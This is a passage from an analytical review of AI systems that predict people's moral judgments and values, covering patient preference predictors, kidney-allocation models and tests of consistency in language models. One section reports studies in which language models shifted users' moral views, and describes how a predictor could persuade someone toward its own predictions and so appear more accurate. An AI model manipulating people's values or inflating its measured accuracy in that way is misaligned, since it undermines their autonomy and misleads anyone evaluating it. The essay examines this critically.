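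Surrogates' accuracy is 68 percent, well above the 50 percent expected from a coin flip, though Earp and colleagues describe it as close to chance and argue that a P4 would only have to be somewhat better. A simple rule applied to every patient can already match surrogates, so a P4 should also beat that rule to justify collecting a patient's emails and health records.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) argues that a P4 is unnecessary where good evidence of a patient's wishes exists and can't help where it doesn't. This is convincing at the extremes, such as when a patient has left clear written instructions or no personal data at all. For the many patients in between, a model might combine scattered evidence that a relative might miss, but whether models can do this well enough has to be tested.

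*Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) objects that predictors ignore the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships. Timing matters because, according to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026), most patients' wishes about end-of-life care are stable, but about 30 percent change unpredictably. Researchers also usually can't check a prediction when it matters most, because the patient may never recover, and one who does may have come to see things differently. Earp and colleagues therefore propose testing a P4 on hypothetical scenarios, as researchers do with surrogates.

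Surrogates have mixed views of patient preference predictors. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, while the other five said they based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen. Many wanted to keep control over how a predictor is used, and some feared hospitals would use one to deny expensive care.

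Funer and Hempeler (2026) would rather invest in digital tools that help people record their wishes in advance. Asking patients while they can still answer is a small burden compared with a wrong decision about life support. Earp and colleagues discuss a proposal that combines the two approaches, in which a P4 drafts the instructions and the patient corrects them before losing the ability to decide.

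### Changing the views a model is meant to predict

The National University of Singapore is developing a version of the P4 that learns what matters to patients by taking them through scenarios. A language model that learns someone's values by discussing them with that person could also change those values.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested this with two versions of GPT-4o, one programmed to reason from moral rules and the other from outcomes. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. The researchers used process dissociation to estimate each person's aversion to harm (D) and concern for outcomes (U).

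The rule-based version raised D and the outcome-based version raised U. Both changes were still clear two weeks later, although the rise in D had partly faded. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the rule-based group would have had a higher D than a random person from the other group about 74 percent of the time right after the conversations and 65 percent two weeks later. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent.

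Unlike the first study, the second, with 274 Americans, included a control group that did not talk with a model. The same shifts appeared, and the rule-based version also lowered U. Participants then rated 11 proposed policies that the conversations had not covered, including mandatory vaccination and gun restrictions. The researchers estimate that, by raising D, the rule-based version made people less willing to vote for each of the 11. The outcome-based version had no significant effect of this kind.

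These studies are good evidence that a model can influence moral judgments, at least when its designers have programmed it to argue from one principle. It is less certain that people's general moral outlook changed. The first study used the same 20 dilemmas throughout, so some participants may have remembered what they concluded in the conversation. The policy results involve new questions, but they estimate only the part of the difference between the groups that passes through D or U.

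This kind of influence can make a predictor look more accurate than it is. Suppose an assistant mispredicts Ana's answers to 20 of 100 questions, and talking with it then persuades her to adopt the answers it predicted on five of them. Its accuracy rises from 80 to 85 percent, although it has learned nothing about her. Researchers can detect this by recording some of her answers before the conversations and by comparing her with people who never talked with the assistant.

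It also weakens the case for matching a person's latest answer, which may partly reflect the assistant's own arguments. The assistant might have persuaded Ana with good reasons that she would endorse on reflection, or it might have manipulated her. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that manipulation occurs when a system pushes someone into situations where their choices serve their values badly. To apply that test to Ana, the assistant would have to know her values independently of her choices.

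## Whether accurate prediction amounts to a model of human values

Suppose an assistant predicts nearly all of Ana's kidney choices correctly, and its developer advertises it as a model of her values. The developer could be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The system predicts Ana's judgments | Accuracy on held-out answers, compared with the majority baseline and the person ceiling |
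| It represents how she reaches them | Correct predictions in cases where a different way of deciding would lead to a different answer |
| It captures what she values | Correct predictions in unfamiliar kinds of cases, judgments that fit together, and reasons that she accepts on reflection |

Researchers often infer from a model's accurate predictions that it captures human values, without arguing for that step. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, most of them widely cited. The majority never define values and instead rely heavily on preferences, meaning choices between options.

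### Similar accuracy, different reasons

Cousins and colleagues fitted three models to P4, the hard-to-predict participant in the first kidney study. The two-stage model scored 78 percent, the logistic regression 76 percent and the decision tree 70 percent, but they describe P4's reasoning differently.

| Pattern in P4's choices | Two-stage model | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
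| Dependents and drinking matter most | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Past crimes hardly matter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Life gained matters only for patients without dependents | Yes | No | Yes |
| Having one dependent instead of none matters much more than having two instead of one | Yes | No | Yes |
| Life gained and drinking have thresholds in some cases | Yes | No | No |

The 2-point gap between the two best models is about two answers per test, too few to show which description is right. Nobody knows what rule P4 used, if any.

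Cousins and colleagues did know the rules their simulated choosers followed. One chooser gives a point to whichever patient would gain more life, a point to each patient with any dependents, and a point to each patient who has waited more than six years. It then adds random noise to the difference in points and picks the patient who comes out ahead. The two-stage model predicted 76 percent of this chooser's choices, logistic regression 74 percent and the decision tree 68 percent. The gaps in accuracy between the models are the same as for P4, but only the two-stage model clearly recovered the thresholds for dependents and waiting time.

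Even the two-stage model can't represent this rule exactly. The simulated chooser gives one point to the patient who would gain more life, however large the difference. The two-stage model scores each patient separately, so if 10 years beats 5 by one point and 15 beats 10 by one point, 15 must beat 5 by two points instead of one. A model can therefore be the most accurate of the three and still get one of the steps wrong.

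The same paper proves that a formula can reproduce any pattern of choices by giving each patient a score and applying some rule to the difference, provided that swapping the patients' positions never affects a choice. Even a circular pattern, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, can be reproduced this way. If the scores are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each pair has its own difference (only 8 and 2 differ by 6), so the rule can list an answer for every pair. Such a formula would fit Ana's choices perfectly even if she never scored any patients, so a good fit may reveal little about how she chooses.

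### What people say about how they decide

Researchers can also ask people how they decide. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation and had each choose between patients in three pairs. Half described thresholds or other patterns that a simple weighted sum doesn't capture. In the same difficult pair, one participant chose the patient who would gain more years of life, and another chose the one who had waited longer. Some participants added up points for each patient. One gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar, which a model with fixed weights can't represent.

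Many participants said that weighing features was closest to what they did, but they could only say which features counted more, not by how much. The researchers did not fit models to participants' choices, so the study can't show whether the weights people state match those a model would learn. The closest case to a mismatch was a participant who said that working hours shouldn't matter, then noticed that they were affecting the decision. A model trained on such choices would give working hours some weight, although the participant had said they should have none.

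Either the choice or the earlier statement could be the participant's real view. The choice may have been a lapse. But the participant had come to see working hours as a sign of quality of life, so the earlier statement may have been hasty. Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview. To measure how far stated and learned weights differ, researchers would need stated weights and a few hundred choices from the same people.

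### When prediction is enough

People's accounts of their own reasons may also be wrong. According to some psychological theories, the reasons people give are justifications and usually not the causes of what they do. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh moral values unconsciously and are aware only of the result. If that is right, a model that matched Ana's explanations might be further from how she actually decides than one that ignored them. Some interview participants confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

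Cousins and colleagues accept that accurate prediction may be enough for uses such as online recommendations. They think the process behind a decision matters in medicine and criminal sentencing, where people expect a justification, and in kidney allocation, where there is no agreed right answer to check a model against. One interview participant worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process."

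The process also matters to someone who wants only predictions, because a model that gets it wrong can predict well on familiar cases and badly on new ones. Suppose Ana cares only whether a patient has any dependents, so she is equally likely to pick either of two patients who do. A logistic regression that adds 0.5 to a patient's score for each dependent predicts a 62 percent chance that she picks a patient with two dependents over a patient with one, which is only 12 percentage points too high. If the first patient has six dependents, it predicts 92 percent, which is 42 points too high. If the training data include no patients with more than two dependents, a test on similar patients will barely reveal the error.

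### Unfamiliar kinds of cases

If a model has captured something Ana values, it should also help predict her answers to different questions. Some evidence suggests that moral priorities carry over in this way. *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* reviews studies in which how much people prioritized loyalty over fairness predicted their attitudes to whistleblowing, and how much they prioritized purity or liberty over care predicted reluctance to be vaccinated against Covid-19. But most of these studies calculated priorities by subtracting one questionnaire score from another, without having people choose between the values. A link across people also doesn't show how often a model would predict one person's attitude correctly.

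Judgments of the same acts may also depend on how people are asked about them. In *Moral preference reversals*, people who rated acts separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few. When people rated the two acts side by side, the order reversed. A model trained on separate ratings would therefore mispredict the side-by-side ratings. That error could mean that the model failed to capture what people value, or that people had no settled view to predict.

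### Whether a person's judgments fit together

One way to look for a settled view is to check whether a person's judgments contradict one another. Guzmán and colleagues gave 1,745 people a dilemma about ending a war, in which bombing civilians would save a larger number of soldiers. Participants could choose a compromise, and 71 percent did at least once. Each person answered 21 versions with different numbers, then answered them again after the researchers changed whether the civilians had supported the war or whether the soldiers had volunteered.

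Suppose Ana can either save 2 million civilians and no soldiers or accept a compromise that saves 1 million civilians and 2 million soldiers, and she accepts the compromise. In another version of the choice, the compromise would save 1 million civilians and 3 million soldiers, but she chooses to save 2 million civilians and no soldiers. She has rejected a better compromise than the one she accepted, so no ranking of the outcomes can explain both choices if saving more people is always better.

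Between 71 and 78 percent of participants never contradicted themselves in this way, depending on who was willing to take part in the war, compared with about 1 percent of simulated people who answered at random. Anyone who always saves all the civilians avoids contradictions automatically, so the results for people who compromised are more informative. Between 58 and 64 percent of them had no contradictions. The test is demanding because a single random slip would give most perfectly consistent people at least one contradiction.

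The weights still depended on the circumstances. In a formula fitted to the average answers, civilians had a weight of 0.61 and soldiers 0.39 when neither group had wanted the war. The civilians' weight rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. A system that learned only the first set of weights would mispredict people's answers in the other two cases, even though those answers were consistent within each case.

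Consistent answers don't show how people produce them either. Guzmán and colleagues argue that people must be computing which option is most right, and that dual-process theory can't explain such consistent compromises. Joshua Greene, who proposed that theory, replied that it allows for compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to Greene* that this isn't enough, because the theory has no mechanism that would keep the compromises consistent. This criticism of the current theory is fair, but it doesn't rule out every other process that could lead to the same answers.

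### Testing language models for a moral ranking

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, ran a similar test on five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked each model which of two moral violations was worse, such as an act of disloyalty or an act of physical harm. Each set of questions covered all 21 pairs of seven moral principles. The researchers gave every model six sets of different severity, each in two orders, for a total of 60 sets of answers.

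They then checked whether each set fits a ranking. A set doesn't fit if, for example, a model treats harm as worse than disloyalty, disloyalty as worse than unfairness, and unfairness as worse than harm. The table compares the results with those of *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, a study of 28 people by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues.

| Pattern | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Answers follow one ranking at least half the time on every pair | 36 of 60 sets | All 28 |
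| Answers depart from one ranking only rarely (at most 10 percent of the time for the models) | 8 of 60 sets | Poor fit |
| Answers could come from a mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 sets | All 28 |

Thirty-six of the 60 sets fit a single ranking, far more than chance would produce, since random answers to 21 pairs do so only about once in 400 tries. But a model that favors whichever violation comes first can also appear to have a ranking. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or how the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Most of these models therefore had no stable ranking for a developer to compare with human values.

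The contrast with people is less clear than it looks in the table. According to Wasson and colleagues, the human study pooled answers across different questions, and pooling can create a ranking that none of the separate sets contains. In this invented example, both sets of answers are circular, but averaging them produces a ranking.

| Probability of judging | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
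| A worse than B | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| B worse than C | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| A worse than C | 40% | 80% | 60% |

When the researchers averaged each model's answers in this way, four of the five models passed both of the tests that all 28 people had passed. For three of those four, the averaged ranking did not match any of the model's separate sets.

The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and better models now exist. GPT-5.2 did best, giving a consistent ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. Passing wouldn't prove that a model has moral values, since a model that ranked violations alphabetically would pass too. Consistency is also the wrong goal for a digital twin, because if Ana's judgments are circular, an accurate imitation of her should give circular judgments as well.

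### Judgments as evidence of values

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a list of preferences leaves out the most important part. It shows which options a person prefers but not why, and the reasons determine what the person will prefer in a new case.

In the kidney interviews, participants who favored patients with longer waits gave different reasons, including fairness to those who had waited and the suffering that years of dialysis cause. Suppose Ana's reason is fairness, Ben's is dialysis, and a model has learned the same weight on waiting time for both. If a patient has waited for years without needing dialysis, Ana will still count the wait in the patient's favor and Ben won't, but the model will predict the same answer for both.

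Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in three steps. The person judges the options by each value separately, weighs those judgments against one another where possible, and then chooses. When weighing isn't possible, the person may find neither option better without finding them equally good. An example is a choice between a democracy where they risk poverty and a secure country without political freedom. If the options were equally good, adding a small bonus to one would decide the choice, but often it doesn't. The logistic choice rule can't represent such cases, because it gives every option a single number.

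Defenders of simpler models can reply that better features would solve much of the problem. For example, a weighted sum could distinguish Ana from Ben if years on dialysis were a separate feature. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that some moral concepts, such as whether everyone could act the same way, are too complex to treat as observable features. But Kwon and colleagues calculated that one by simulating people leaving a line, then used the result in a weighted sum. It is harder to know which features will matter to Ana in a case she hasn't faced yet.

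People can also disagree without having different values. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, point out that nobody has the time or attention to both consider everyone affected by a decision and follow every consequence. Ana might think briefly about many people while Ben thinks carefully about a few, and they might reach opposite judgments even though they care about the same things. A model fitted to their answers would wrongly attribute different values to them.

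Kanwal and colleagues conclude that AI systems should expand their capacity for moral reasoning instead of imitating human judgments, because imitation would copy human limits. But they measure better reasoning against a fixed moral goal that their theory doesn't supply. Developers who wanted that goal to reflect human values would still have to learn it partly from people's judgments.

Even perfect prediction would not by itself reveal a person's values, because different values can explain the same behavior, a problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and effort. Under that assumption, careful decisions are better evidence of a person's values than hasty ones, and there is little reason to believe that Ana always does the opposite of what she wants. The assumption is plausible, but her choices alone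 can't confirm it.

Demanding certainty would be unreasonable, because people learn one another's values from the same kind of evidence. Ana's friends know what she cares about from what she does, what she says, and how she responds when the two conflict. If a system predicted her answers in unfamiliar cases, for reasons she accepted after considering objections, there would be similar grounds for saying that it models her values. Her acceptance would be weaker evidence if the system had persuaded her.
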